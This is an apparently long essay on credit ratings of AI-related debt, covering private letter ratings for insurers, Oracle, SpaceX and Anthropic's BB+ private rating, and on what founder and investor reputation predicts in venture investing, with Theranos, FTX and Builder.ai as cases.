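Demand for lenient grades has moved to a market that few outsiders can see. When an American insurer makes a loan, the capital it must hold depends on the loan's grade, and an unrated loan counts as the riskiest kind. The insurer can ask for a grade from the valuation office of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body, or it can use a private letter rating, which an agency shows only to the issuer and selected investors.

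Smaller agencies issue most of these private ratings, including Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), Morningstar DBRS, HR Ratings and Egan-Jones. Insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds grew from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to 12.2% of their bond holdings, according to Columbia Business School research reported by Private Equity Wire.

An NAIC study compared some of these grades with those of the NAIC's own office, using 109 securities that the office had graded before they received a private rating in 2023. The private grade was higher for about 80% of them and lower for 4%, and it averaged 2.74 notches higher overall. Small agencies rated all eight securities whose grades rose by six notches or more. These figures come from *Financial Times* articles that Scope Ratings (2026), a European agency with its own interest in the argument, sent to the European Union's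 markets regulator. KBRA called the study "statistically unsound", and the NAIC withdrew it for further editing in May 2025.

KBRA had a point, because an insurer that thinks the NAIC's grade is too low is the one most likely to pay for a second opinion. Suppose that the NAIC office and a private agency are both unbiased and make independent errors with a standard deviation of σ notches, and that insurers switch only when the private grade is higher. Among the securities that switch, the average gap is

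2σ / √π ≈ 1.13σ

If each side's errors had a standard deviation of one notch, honest grading would produce a gap of 1.13 notches. A gap of 2.74 notches would require a standard deviation of about 2.4. Selection could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but it can explain all of it only if one or both graders are very imprecise, which would be a problem in itself.

The Columbia study is much larger, covering more than $4 trillion of assets, according to The Royal Gazette. Bloomberg's *Inflated 'Private' Ratings Mask Credit Risk, Columbia Study Says* (2026) reports its conclusion that private ratings systematically understate risk. Institutional Investor quotes its finding that bonds moved from the regulator's office to a private agency were upgraded more than four times as often as they were downgraded, but this finding has the same selection problem. The bonds' later performance is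 a better test. The study's tables, cited in KBRA's rebuttal, *Private Credit* (2026), show that insurers later wrote down privately rated bonds more often than publicly rated bonds with the same regulatory grade, yet agencies downgraded the private ones less often. This is hard to explain by selection alone and suggests that agencies are too slow to lower private ratings after bad news.

KBRA replied that the strongest evidence showed only "pockets of regulatory sensitivity", and that insurers' response to a change in the capital rules was concentrated in high-yield (junk) bonds. KBRA sells these ratings, but some independent evidence also supports a milder reading. In *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Drexler and Polacek (2026) estimated that privately rated bonds carry extra risk worth three notches. A substantial part of that risk came from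 the bonds being harder to sell, which matters less to an insurer that can hold them to maturity.

The same paper found that the life insurers most affected by a proposed change in capital charges had sharply increased their use of private ratings. If insurers know that the bonds are riskier than their ratings indicate and still want the ratings, the ratings serve mainly to reduce the capital that regulators require. Partnoy's idea that agencies sell regulatory licenses fits this market well. The insurers are less naive than many buyers of AAA mortgage securities were, but the ratings let them hold less of the capital that protects their policyholders. Life insurers would need $30 billion to $35 billion more capital if regulators used their own grades instead, according to an Absolute Strategy Research estimate in one of the articles that Scope Ratings collected.

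Egan-Jones has attracted the most criticism. It had about 20 analysts and issued more than 3,600 ratings in 2024, roughly 180 per analyst. The firm replied that many of these were routine updates, that its analysts have an average of more than 13 days to rate a new deal, and that fewer of its privately rated borrowers have defaulted than its grades would predict. The SEC nevertheless questioned in March 2026 whether the firm could "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Egan-Jones said that its ratings are paid for mainly by investors, "thereby assuring independence".

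After 2008, many critics of the issuer-pays model wanted investors to pay for ratings instead. Charging investors makes an agency more independent of the borrower, but some investors also benefit from generous ratings. An insurer that buys a loan, for example, needs less capital if the loan has a high rating.

Regulators have been slow to respond. In August 2024 the NAIC voted to let its office challenge ratings it considers unreasonable. Insurance Business' *KBRA disputes findings of Columbia private-credit risk paper* dates that power from January 2026, while KBRA's *Private Credit* gives a later start because of a delay. Bermuda stopped recognising Egan-Jones's ratings in January 2026. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that in June the NAIC turned its attention to the credit risk of data centres, on which AI companies depend.

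### Debt that relies on a stronger company

By October 2025, companies closely tied to AI owed $1.2 trillion of investment-grade debt, according to JPMorgan figures in Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025). This was 14% of the market and more than banks owed. The total includes Apple and the electricity company Duke Energy, which would have plenty of income without AI. The riskier borrowing is often for a single project, and its rating may depend mostly on who has promised to pay if the project earns too little.

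Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana became a model for such deals. A new company, 80% owned by the investment firm Blue Owl, raised the debt, and Meta rents the data centre. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta. Its analysts thought the project fairly risky by itself but gave it credit for Meta's support, as a column in The Information explains. Meta had guaranteed the data centre's value in case it stopped renting before a certain date. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the data centre were worth $14 billion, Meta would owe the difference.

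Lenders to Hyperion don't need to know whether AI will be profitable, because they have a guarantee and not just Meta's reputation. S&P had to read the contract carefully, which agencies are well equipped to do. The grade is very weak evidence of the return on Meta's AI spending.

Moody's applied the same reasoning when it gave an A3 rating to a loan to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power. That is four notches above junk, although CoreWeave's own ratings are junk. The loan is safer than the company because the lenders have a claim on the chips and on a customer's contract to pay for using them. The contract matters more than the chips, whose resale value may fall quickly when better ones appear or many lenders try to sell at once.

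Google has likewise backed the debt of two former bitcoin miners, TeraWulf and Cipher, which could otherwise have borrowed only at junk rates, if at all. Semafor compares such support to that of the bond insurers Ambac and MBIA, whose guarantees gave AAA ratings to more than $1 trillion of debt before 2008. When agencies downgraded the insurers, every bond they had insured lost that rating too. Google and Meta are far stronger than those insurers because they have large advertising businesses and guarantees are only a sideline. But a slump that makes lenders call on a guarantee is also likely to weaken a guarantor that spends heavily on AI, so an agency shouldn't treat the borrower's and guarantor's risks as independent.

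Some data centre debt has received AAA ratings. One example is a September 2026 deal by TechCore, a vehicle of the investment firm GI Partners, backed by a single redeveloped data centre in Illinois. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* cited the publication's January 2007 comment that another exotic security was "probably not the same kind of triple-A as the Swiss government".

A top tranche on one building has to get its safety from tenants' leases and from subordination, because there are no other assets to pool. If a data centre is worth $1 billion and the top tranche is $400 million, its holders lose money only if the rent stops and the building then sells for less than $400 million. The rating therefore depends on one large assumption about what a data centre would sell for when tenants no longer want it, rather than on the mistaken correlations that ruined the CDOs. There is little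 history of such sales in a slump, but the agency can allow for that by requiring more subordination.

Even a careful agency sees only part of this market. David Tsui, who leads S&P's work on technology companies, told The Information that "there are a lot of things that don't come to us", and that S&P saw nothing of what happened inside OpenAI.

### Debt that relies on future profits

Large cloud companies can borrow because their existing businesses make money. Ramaswamy calculated from S&P's published method that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could each borrow close to $200 billion more and keep their ratings. S&P noted in 2026 that the large cloud companies do not quantify the returns on their AI spending. An analyst can still give them a high rating if advertising and ordinary computing services bring in enough to repay the debt, but such a rating is not evidence that the AI investments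 are sound.

Oracle is a harder case, because it is borrowing heavily compared with what it earns. On 9 July 2026 S&P cut it to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued that S&P should have cut the rating further. On S&P's forecasts, Oracle's debt will rise by 412% and its revenue by 239% between the fiscal years 2022 and 2028. Its free cash flow, the cash left over after investment, is negative from 2025 through 2027. S&P had also raised its forecast of Oracle's investment spending in 2027 from $60 billion to $95 billion after talking to the company.

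On a call four days after the downgrade, S&P's analysts said Oracle's financial ratios were not investment grade at that point. They kept the company at investment grade because they expected its AI contracts to produce cash in their third, fourth and fifth years, and said they were "still giving the company time to prove their business case". They called Oracle and SpaceX outliers among investment-grade companies. S&P also warned that it could lower the rating if Oracle failed to generate free cash flow in 2028.

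Koharki criticizes S&P for expecting Oracle's interest costs to rise by only 271%, which implies that the average interest rate on its debt will fall by about 28%. That would be odd for a borrower whose finances are getting worse. Timing could explain part of the fall, since debt taken on late in the year incurs only a few months' interest that year.

He also notes that insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years had recently cost more than 2% of the amount insured per year. With the usual assumption that lenders recover 40% after a default, the implied chance of default is

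2% / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 3.3% a year, or about 15% over five years

The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk. But the price shows that some investors were already looking beyond the rating to judge the risk, which few buyers of AAA mortgage securities did in 2006.

SpaceX, which combines rockets, satellites and AI, sold $86 billion of shares in June 2026 and borrowed $20 billion in the bond market ten days later. Moody's, S&P and Fitch rated it Baa1, BBB+ and BBB, even though it was losing money. According to GlobalCapital, its cash of $94 billion exceeded its total liabilities of $66 billion. Cash it already holds is a better reason for an investment-grade rating than Oracle's expected cash flow, although bondholders still have to trust SpaceX not to spend too much of it.

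### Anthropic's first credit rating

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had no debt on its balance sheet at the end of June 2026. It financed its chips through partners. In May, Apollo and Blackstone were looking for investors in a debt deal of about $36 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, backed the payments on the largest portions of the deal, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Blackstone work on $36 billion debt deal for Anthropic* (2026).

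About $4.4 billion of the debt had no such backing and exposed lenders directly to Anthropic. For that portion, KBRA gave the company a private rating of BB+, the highest junk grade, in June. The rating stayed secret until the *Financial Times* obtained documents in October. According to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, a Chinese account of that reporting, KBRA received Anthropic's revenue, adjusted operating income and the company's own forecast for the second quarter. It did not receive free cash flow or EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax and the gradual write-off of assets), two of the most basic figures in credit analysis. KBRA's analysts filled the gaps with assumptions and used a "risk score" in place of a full financial model.

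They also lacked the detailed terms of notes worth up to $42 billion that Anthropic might issue to pay Broadcom for leased chips, a serious gap because a lender needs to know who else has a claim on the company. But Anthropic's revenue forecast was cautious. The company predicted $10.9 billion for the second quarter and took in $11.5 billion.

KBRA knew less about Anthropic's finances than a lender would normally want, but it also promised much less than Moody's did with an Aaa. BB+ is openly a speculative rating, and buyers demanded a yield of about 8.5% on the junior debt, compared with 5.75% on the senior debt that Broadcom backed. At the junior yield, interest on the $30.6 billion of senior debt would have been roughly $840 million a year higher. Part of that gap exists because senior lenders are repaid first, but it gives an idea of what Broadcom's backing is worth.

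On 8 September the *Financial Times* reported that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, two of the banks closest to the planned share offerings of Anthropic and OpenAI, were lobbying the main agencies to rate both companies investment grade once they were listed. Rao (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that the bankers wanted the ratings quickly, to give the companies access to the corporate bond market. An investment-grade rating would let Anthropic borrow from many insurers and pension funds that can buy little or no junk debt.

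By October, banks were preparing another chip deal of about $60 billion, with $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt (EconoTimes, *FT Reports Anthropic's BB+ Rating*, 2026). Late that month, Blackstone told investors that Anthropic might get a junk rating after its IPO, although Blackstone had earlier expected investment grade (EconoTimes, *FT: Blackstone Says Anthropic Could Get Below-Investment-Grade Rating After IPO*, 2026). This change of mind is more informative than a critic's doubts because Blackstone had helped arrange Anthropic's financing and had reason to be optimistic.

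Shareholders were much more enthusiastic. On 18 November, Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*). Days later, bond investors still expected the agencies to rate its debt as junk, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in International Business Times' *Anthropic Raised Billions In A Record IPO* (2026).

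Both groups could be right. A 20% risk of collapse is worth taking for shareholders who will triple their money if the company survives, but it makes its bonds junk.

The bond investors were worried about Anthropic's commitments to spend about $900.9 billion on computing through 2045, including $70.7 billion within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and a full year at that rate would fall slightly short of the first year's commitments. Anthropic could still meet them, since it had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June and then raised $81.3 billion more, and its revenue had grown by nearly half in a single quarter. But the cash and the new funding together cover only about a fifth of the total commitments, and paying the rest depends on continued growth or more money from investors.

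A company worth $1.5 trillion can raise $75 billion by selling new shares worth 5% of its value, so GlobalCapital's warning that a high share price can't repay debt is a little too strict. But the company would most need to sell shares after customers and investors had lost confidence, when the shares would fetch far less. Subprime borrowers lost the chance to refinance in much the same way.

### Are the agencies giving way?

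Moody's, S&P and Fitch do not appear to have published a rating of Anthropic by early December 2026, so the lobbying shows only what the banks want. Banks routinely argue a client's case to agencies, and a good argument can correct a mistake. Lobbying becomes a problem if the agency fears that refusing will lose it business, as S&P and Moody's feared in the mortgage market.

Some of that fear must remain, since AI companies and their partners plan to sell a great deal of debt and they choose which agencies to hire. GlobalCapital called the situation "glaringly reminiscent" of the years before 2008 and expected companies to press for new measures that make them look better than cash flow does. The best evidence for this view is S&P's treatment of Oracle. By its own account, S&P gave Oracle an investment-grade rating, even though Oracle's current ratios don't qualify, because it believed a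 forecast that it also described as uncertain.

There is also good evidence of resistance by the agencies. S&P downgraded Oracle and explained its doubts in public, where Koharki could use them against it. KBRA, which critics accuse of leniency, stopped one notch short of the grade that would have been most valuable to Anthropic. In late 2025 S&P gave its lowest score to tether, the largest stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold its value at one dollar), despite loud complaints from its issuer. The columnist in The Information took the tether score and the work on Hyperion as signs that agencies could restrain the boom.

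The second reading fits the public ratings of AI borrowers somewhat better so far. Their grades range from AAA to junk, usually for reasons that an outsider can check, and the borrowers' weaknesses are widely known. If an S&P analyst is too generous to Oracle, the daily prices of its bonds will show that investors disagree, whereas in 2006 hardly anyone was checking the loans behind an AAA tranche. The first reading is more convincing for private ratings, where outsiders can't see the grade or the analysis, and the insurer that buys the debt may want a high grade as much as the borrower does. KBRA's rating of Anthropic was private, and the public learned how little data it was based on only because someone leaked the documents.

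## What founder and investor reputation predicts in venture investing

No agency rates the shares of a young private company, so venture investors do their own checks. They also consider where the founders studied and worked, whether they have built a successful company before, and which well-known investors already own shares. A founder's past success is a real but modest advantage, while investors appear to give too much weight to elite schools. It is hardest to judge how well a famous backer predicts success, because the backer's name itself helps the company succeed.

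### How venture investors choose

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms. The average firm considered 200 companies a year and invested in four. For each investment, it spent 118 hours on due diligence (investigating a company before buying shares) and called ten references. Few buyers of AAA mortgage securities did comparable research before buying.

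When surveyed, 47% of firms named the management team as the most important factor, and 37% named something about the business, such as the product or the market. Firms that invest early, when there is little else to judge, were more likely to put the team first. Only 32% of health care investors, who can often examine a company's patents, put the team first, while 55% chose the business.

About 44% of the firms said they often make gut decisions, and only 11% analyze their past investments quantitatively. The lack of analysis is more worrying, because an investor who never compares old judgments with results can't discover that a credential has stopped predicting success. Nearly all respondents thought the team contributed to their successes (96%) and to their failures (92%), but it is easy to find reasons to praise founders after a company has done well.

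*Attracting Early Stage Investors* (Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws, 2017) reports an experiment on what investors respond to, run with AngelList, a website that introduces start-ups to investors. AngelList sent nearly 17,000 emails to 4,500 active investors and randomly varied which facts each email showed about a start-up. Information about the founders made the average investor more interested, but information about the company's progress with customers or the names of its existing investors did not.

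Investors who were experts in the field responded to the team as strongly as everyone else, Bernstein told Stanford Graduate School of Business. Experts can judge an idea for themselves, so they should have responded less if the founders mattered only as a hint that the idea was good. Bernstein concluded that investors care about the team because it has to carry out the idea. He and his co-authors consider this rational, and it probably is, but an investor can be right to use a credential and still give it too much weight. The experiment measured interest in an email, which is much weaker than a decision to invest.

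### Schools and earlier employers

Testing a credential properly requires knowing what happened to the companies that investors didn't back. In *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, Lyonnet and Stern (2025) used French government records on 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010, some with venture money and some without. They had more than a hundred facts about each company from the time of its founding, and tax records showing how it did afterwards. They trained a program on the companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006, then used it to predict the results of those founded in 2010.

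Investors often backed companies that the program rated highly. The median venture-backed company ranked at the 83rd percentile for predicted chance of a successful exit, meaning a sale or stock market listing that lets investors cash out. But investors also backed companies that the program predicted would do badly, and they did.

Founders from elite schools succeeded more often than others, but they were three times as likely to receive funding as the effect of their schooling on the exit predictions would justify. By the same measure, founders based in Paris were twice as likely to receive funding as justified, and men were 1.4 times as likely.

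Lyonnet and Stern think investors make this mistake because they are looking for the next huge success and compare each founder with the people behind the last ones. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 new companies become huge successes, and that graduates of elite schools founded 2,000 of the companies, including 20 of the huge successes. Their chance of a huge success is then 1%, about twelve times the chance for everyone else. An elite degree is therefore a useful signal, but an investor who thinks mainly of the 20 successes will expect far too much from the other 1,980 companies.

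The cost appears to be large. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that dropping the half of investments with the worst predicted outcomes would have raised the average return multiple (money returned divided by money invested) by 40%. This figure is rough because they had to estimate returns from how the companies turned out.

Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, object that the French data don't show which companies the investors considered. Some of the most promising founders may never have wanted a venture fund as a shareholder. Lyonnet and Stern partly answer this by choosing only among companies in the industries and places where venture investors were active. Picking the companies predicted to perform best from this group would still have raised the return multiple by 50%. The program's predictions also separated good companies from bad ones among those that had received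 venture money, which had clearly all been willing to take it.

Investors may overrate elite schooling by more than the study suggests. Elite graduates may succeed more often partly because they get more money, which would make their schooling look more useful than it is.

Davenport reached a similar conclusion about the US in a 2022 paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* (2022). According to LeCompte's *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, Davenport studied 16,054 start-ups from accelerators, short training programs for new companies. He trained his model on data from 2009 to 2013 and tested it on data from 2014 to 2016. About half the investments were predictably bad, meaning that an ordinary stock index fund had a higher expected return. Replacing them with the index would have raised the investors' cumulative return by 10%,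 before fees.

This is weaker evidence about credentials. Davenport calls his evidence that investors rely too much on founders' backgrounds only "suggestive". Jang and Kaplan point out that his data came from PitchBook, a commercial database that shows what is known about a company now, not what investors knew when they bought. A program trained on such records may benefit from hindsight. Three years is also a short test in a business where one very large success can outweigh hundreds of failures.

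Jang and Kaplan avoided the hindsight problem by using the records of a single venture firm in Chicago. From 2015 to 2021 the firm considered 8,815 deals, studied 366 closely and invested in 114. It scored each of the 366 on its team, market, product and prospects for later funding or sale, and the researchers compared those scores with what happened afterwards.

The firm had some ability to choose promising companies. About 32% of the companies it backed went on to raise more than $10 million, compared with 15% of those it studied and rejected. A high team score predicted that a company would raise at least $1 million, but not whether it would raise more than $10 million or survive. The product and market scores were better predictors of those two outcomes.

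One explanation is that the team score predicts what other investors will like. If those investors judge founders by the same credentials, a company with impressive founders will raise its first million whether or not it has a good product. But the result may understate the value of a good team, because the 366 companies had already passed a first screening. Those with unimpressive founders probably passed because something else about them was unusually good. The team score also covered the founders' skills, experience and passion, so it is a poor test of schooling alone.

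There is less research on famous employers. *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) cites a study of medical device companies in which founders who had worked at prominent firms obtained higher valuations, earlier funding and quicker product approval. Valuations and funding depend on investors' opinions, so those results might reflect only the employer's name. Quicker approval is better evidence that the founders had learned something useful in their earlier jobs, which were in the same industry.

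### Founders who have succeeded before

A past success is more directly relevant than a degree. Gompers and colleagues followed 8,753 founders of 3,796 venture-backed companies that received their first funding by 2000. They counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007. With other differences held constant, these were the predicted chances of success:

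| Founder's record | Predicted chance of going public |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with an earlier venture-backed company | 30.3% |
| Failed with an earlier venture-backed company | 21.8% |
| First venture-backed company | 20.9% |

(Some accounts give 20% for founders who had failed and 18% for first-timers. Those figures also appear in Lerner (2010), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital*, a summary of the paper, and probably come from an earlier draft.)

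Founders with a past success have odds of about 0.43 of succeeding again, 1.6 times the 0.26 for first-time founders. This advantage is useful but much smaller than many people would guess, and about 70% of the previously successful founders did not repeat their success. Experience alone seems to add almost nothing, since founders who had failed before did about as well as first-time founders. Even this comparison may overstate the value of experience, because it leaves out founders who couldn't raise money again, who probably included the worst of those who had failed.

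Part of the advantage comes from starting the right kind of company at the right time. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. The researchers used the success rate of companies started in the same industry and year to separate a founder's good timing from good management, and found that both predicted how the founder's next company would do.

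The researchers argue that timing is a skill, because founders who started in a good industry and year tended to do so again. The evidence is fairly thin. Around 61% of second companies were in the same industry as the first, and some industries did well for years, so founders could have repeated their good timing by staying in the same industry. When the researchers controlled for both industry and year, the tendency shrank by almost 90% and was no longer statistically significant. But these controls also remove most of the differences that a skilled founder could exploit, so the test doesn't prove that timing was luck.

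Gompers and colleagues also found an effect that looks more like reputation. Founders who timed their first company well also did better than others in their industry with their second. Good management in the first company didn't predict good timing in the second, as it should have if the two skills simply went together. The researchers think that engineers prefer to work for a founder who has already succeeded, and customers prefer to buy from one, which gives the new company an advantage.

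Investors did not pay more for companies whose founders had succeeded before, so they got a 30% chance of success for roughly the price of a 21% chance. The researchers could not fully explain this. The data end in 2000, and investors may have since started paying more for founders with a past success.

### Well-known backers

Founders will accept a lower price for their shares to have a reputable investor. Hsu's *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* compares competing offers that different investors made to the same start-up. Founders were three times as likely to accept an offer from a highly reputable firm, and such firms bought shares at a discount of 10% to 14%.

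A Knowledge at Wharton article with the same title describes a software company with four offers of about $8 million each. Two investors valued the company at $10 million before the new money, one at $12.5 million and one at $20 million. The founders chose the offer at $12.5 million, from a fund with 33 earlier deals. They gave up 39% of the company, but would have given up about 29% at the highest valuation.

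Companies with experienced backers succeed more often, but mainly when the founders are unproven. In the study of repeat founders, Gompers and colleagues compared companies whose backers were at the 75th percentile for experience with those at the 25th. First-time founders had a 20.9% chance of success with the more experienced backers and a 14.3% chance with the less experienced ones. For founders who had already succeeded, the figures were 32.2% and 31.6%. A later investor who counts a famous founder and a famous fund as two separate reasons for confidence is therefore probably counting some of the same information twice.

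A venture firm's reputation may have begun with luck. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) studied American venture investments made between 1961 and 2008 (46,013 investments, according to IESE (2019)). About a fifth led to an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. Each additional IPO among a firm's first ten investments raised the IPO rate of its later investments by about 1.6 percentage points, or 8% of the average rate. The effect faded over time but lasted a decade or more.

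Nanda and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that this reflects skill at choosing companies. About half of the effect disappeared when they compared firms that invested in the same industry, state, stage and year. They then isolated the part of a firm's early success that came from being in a booming market, which they measured by how well other firms' investments there had done. That part predicted later success just as strongly, even though it did not depend on choosing the best companies within the market. The successful firms were also no better than others at picking promising industries or regions that were new to them.

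After venture firms had early successes, founders and other funds came to see them as good partners and offered them better deals. The firms then invested in later rounds, when it is easier to judge a company, and alongside larger groups of other investors.

Jackson and Strebulaev (2026), in *Human Capital in Venture Capital*, tested the effect of reputation using the Midas List, *Forbes*'s annual ranking of 100 top venture investors. They worked out how *Forbes* compiled the list and compared investors who barely made it with those who barely missed. The two groups had similar records, but in the next few years those on the list were 4% to 8% more likely to have invested in successful companies. The companies they had already invested in did not improve, which suggests that the list brought them better deals rather than making them better advisers.

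The method has two weaknesses. The researchers' reconstruction correctly predicted which American investors were on the list only about 60% of the time, so some of the investors treated as near misses may not have come close to making it. Some of the extra successes were companies that had merely reported high valuations, which depend partly on what other investors think of the backers.

Jackson and Strebulaev see signs of skill elsewhere in their data. Investors with five earlier successes were about 7% more likely to succeed with their next investment, and the top 5% of investors made about 90% of all profits. But access to better deals would produce the same pattern, and luck would produce some of it, since a few enormous winners account for most of the money.

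### Success that funding helps to create

Suppose a famous fund and an obscure one each back 100 equally good companies. Engineers would rather work for companies backed by the famous fund, and customers trust those companies more, so 21 of them succeed, compared with 15 of the obscure fund's. Anyone comparing the two records would conclude that the famous fund is better at choosing companies. Money has a similar effect, because a company with three years of cash can survive mistakes that would bankrupt one with six months' worth.

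Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues measured part of this effect on AngelList's job site in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* The site told a random subset of job seekers that a start-up had a top-tier investor. Those job seekers showed significantly more interest in the same start-up, especially if it was at an early stage. Telling them that the company had recently raised money made no difference, which suggests that they were responding to the investor's reputation rather than the funding.

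A famous backer can therefore be a good sign even if the fund has no special ability to choose companies, because it can help the company hire and sell. A later investor benefits from that help if the share price doesn't already reflect it. The help is useful mainly when the company struggles to find staff or customers. If the company's invention is physically impossible, it won't work even if a famous shareholder attracts better scientists.

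A later investor may also assume that the famous fund has checked the company, which is least safe to assume in a popular funding round. Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, used mobile phone locations to estimate how long investors and start-up employees spent in face-to-face meetings before about 22,000 American deals. When the number of rival investors meeting a company doubled, the eventual investor spent 13% fewer hours with it. The hours were 22% lower when the investor's own firm had made twice as many recent deals per employee.

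Investors who checked less had more very good and very bad outcomes, but their average returns were usually no worse. Checking less may be reasonable for a fund that owns many companies and could lose a deal by being slow. It is much less reasonable for someone who buys into just one of those companies because the fund did. Phone data don't include video calls or documents read at a desk, so investors may have spent some of the missing hours on these other kinds of checking.

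### Headline valuations

A company's valuation is calculated by applying the price of its newest shares to every share, although the newest ones normally come with extra rights. People often treat a high valuation as a credential too, as if experts had examined the company and decided that it was worth, say, $1 billion.

Venture investors usually buy preferred shares. If the company is sold, a holder can either take back the original investment before ordinary shareholders get anything or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional part of the price. The right to be repaid first is called a liquidation preference, and venture investors told Gompers and colleagues that they were relatively unwilling to negotiate over it.

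Suppose an investor pays $100 million for preferred shares that make up 10% of a company, for a headline valuation of $1 billion. The company is equally likely to do well and sell for $1.4 billion or to do badly and sell for $60 million. In the good case, the investor converts to common shares and receives $140 million. In the bad case, the investor takes the whole $60 million. The average is $100 million, so the investor has paid a fair price (ignoring interest). But the average value of the whole company is $730 million, so the headline valuation is 37% too high even though nobody made a mistake or lied.

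Gornall and Strebulaev applied this reasoning to 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020). They used the terms in the companies' legal filings to value each class of shares separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the researchers' estimates of fair value, which put 65 of the companies below $1 billion. Some investors had stronger protection than in the example above, such as a guaranteed return if the company went public or the right to be paid before every other shareholder.

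These estimates depend on a model of how risky the companies are, but it is clear that headline valuations are too high. This also matters to employees, who usually hold ordinary shares or options to buy them. In the example, ordinary shareholders own 90% of the company. Their stake is worth $900 million at the headline valuation, but only $630 million on average. A company can also raise its headline valuation by giving new investors better protection, without becoming any more valuable.

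### Theranos, FTX and Builder.ai

Theranos claimed that it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Elizabeth Holmes had left Stanford at 19 to start it, and its board included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger. By 2014 investors valued it at $9 billion. The SEC later accused it of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors. According to the SEC, Theranos told them it would take in more than $100 million in 2014, but its revenue that year was little more than $100,000.

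The board's credentials were in diplomacy and government, which gave members such as the former secretaries of state no special ability to judge a blood test. Much of the late money came from rich families rather than funds that specialised in medicine. The family of Betsy DeVos, the former US education secretary, invested $100 million. At Holmes's trial, the manager who handled that investment acknowledged that her team had not visited a Theranos testing centre. She said they had worried about losing their place in the deal if they probed too much. Fu and Taylor give this as one of the reasons for lighter checks in popular rounds.

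Some specialists turned Theranos down. MedVenture Associates, a medical technology fund, questioned Holmes early on and got no satisfactory answers. Google's venture fund later sent an employee to take the test at a Walgreens pharmacy, and the visit made the fund doubt the company's claims. Almost any investor could have afforded this kind of simple, direct inspection.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, had better financial credentials. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had a physics degree from MIT and had worked at Jane Street, a respected trading firm. Sequoia Capital, Singapore's state investor Temasek and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan bought shares, and by January 2022 investors valued the company at $32 billion. It failed that November, after about $8 billion of customers' money had gone to Bankman-Fried's own trading firm, Alameda Research.

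Temasek said it had spent about eight months on due diligence on FTX and had read audited accounts that showed a profit, but it still lost $275 million. The weak point was control of the money. FTX had no independent board to supervise Bankman-Fried, and its investors accepted this. Chamath Palihapitiya of the venture firm Social Capital said after the collapse that he had suggested a proper board and safeguards on dealings with related companies, that FTX had rudely refused, and that he had not invested.

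Builder.ai, a London company, said its AI made building an app almost as easy as ordering a pizza. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that human engineers did much of the work the company credited to AI. Microsoft and Qatar's state investment fund still bought shares in 2023. The company collapsed in 2025 after admitting to lenders that its 2024 sales were about a quarter of the $220 million it had told them to expect. The obvious checks would have been to compare reported sales with bank receipts and to call customers. Public accounts of investors who turned the company down are hard to find.

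Juries convicted Holmes and Bankman-Fried of fraud. All three companies attract attention because their backers were so impressive, which makes it hard to draw a general lesson from them. Frauds by unknown founders with unknown investors rarely become famous, so famous frauds will nearly always involve strong credentials, even if strong credentials make fraud less likely. To learn whether a credential or a skipped check matters, an investor would also have to count the honest companies with the same credential or skipped check.

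Harris argues in *Red Flags Are (Mostly) in the Eye of the Beholder*, with Theranos and FTX in mind, that most warning signs are obvious only in hindsight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 start-ups are frauds. Nine of the frauds refuse to show audited accounts, but so do 198 of the honest companies, perhaps because they are too young to have any. Only about 4% of the companies that refuse are frauds. An investor who rejects them all avoids nine frauds but misses 198 honest companies, one of which might have paid for the whole fund. It would be better to treat a refusal as a reason to check further, for example by calling customers or trying the product.

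Stories investors tell afterwards about declining to fund a fraud are also weak evidence of good judgment, because an investor who turns down almost everything will turn down nearly every fraud. Such investors also turn down companies that succeed. Bessemer Venture Partners, one of the oldest American venture firms, publishes a list of successful companies it declined, including Apple, Google and Facebook.

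## AI companies funded before they had a product

Investors gave billions of dollars to the AI companies that critics compare with AAA mortgage securities, even though these companies usually admitted that they had nothing to sell yet. Theranos and Builder.ai, by contrast, claimed to have working products.

### Safe Superintelligence

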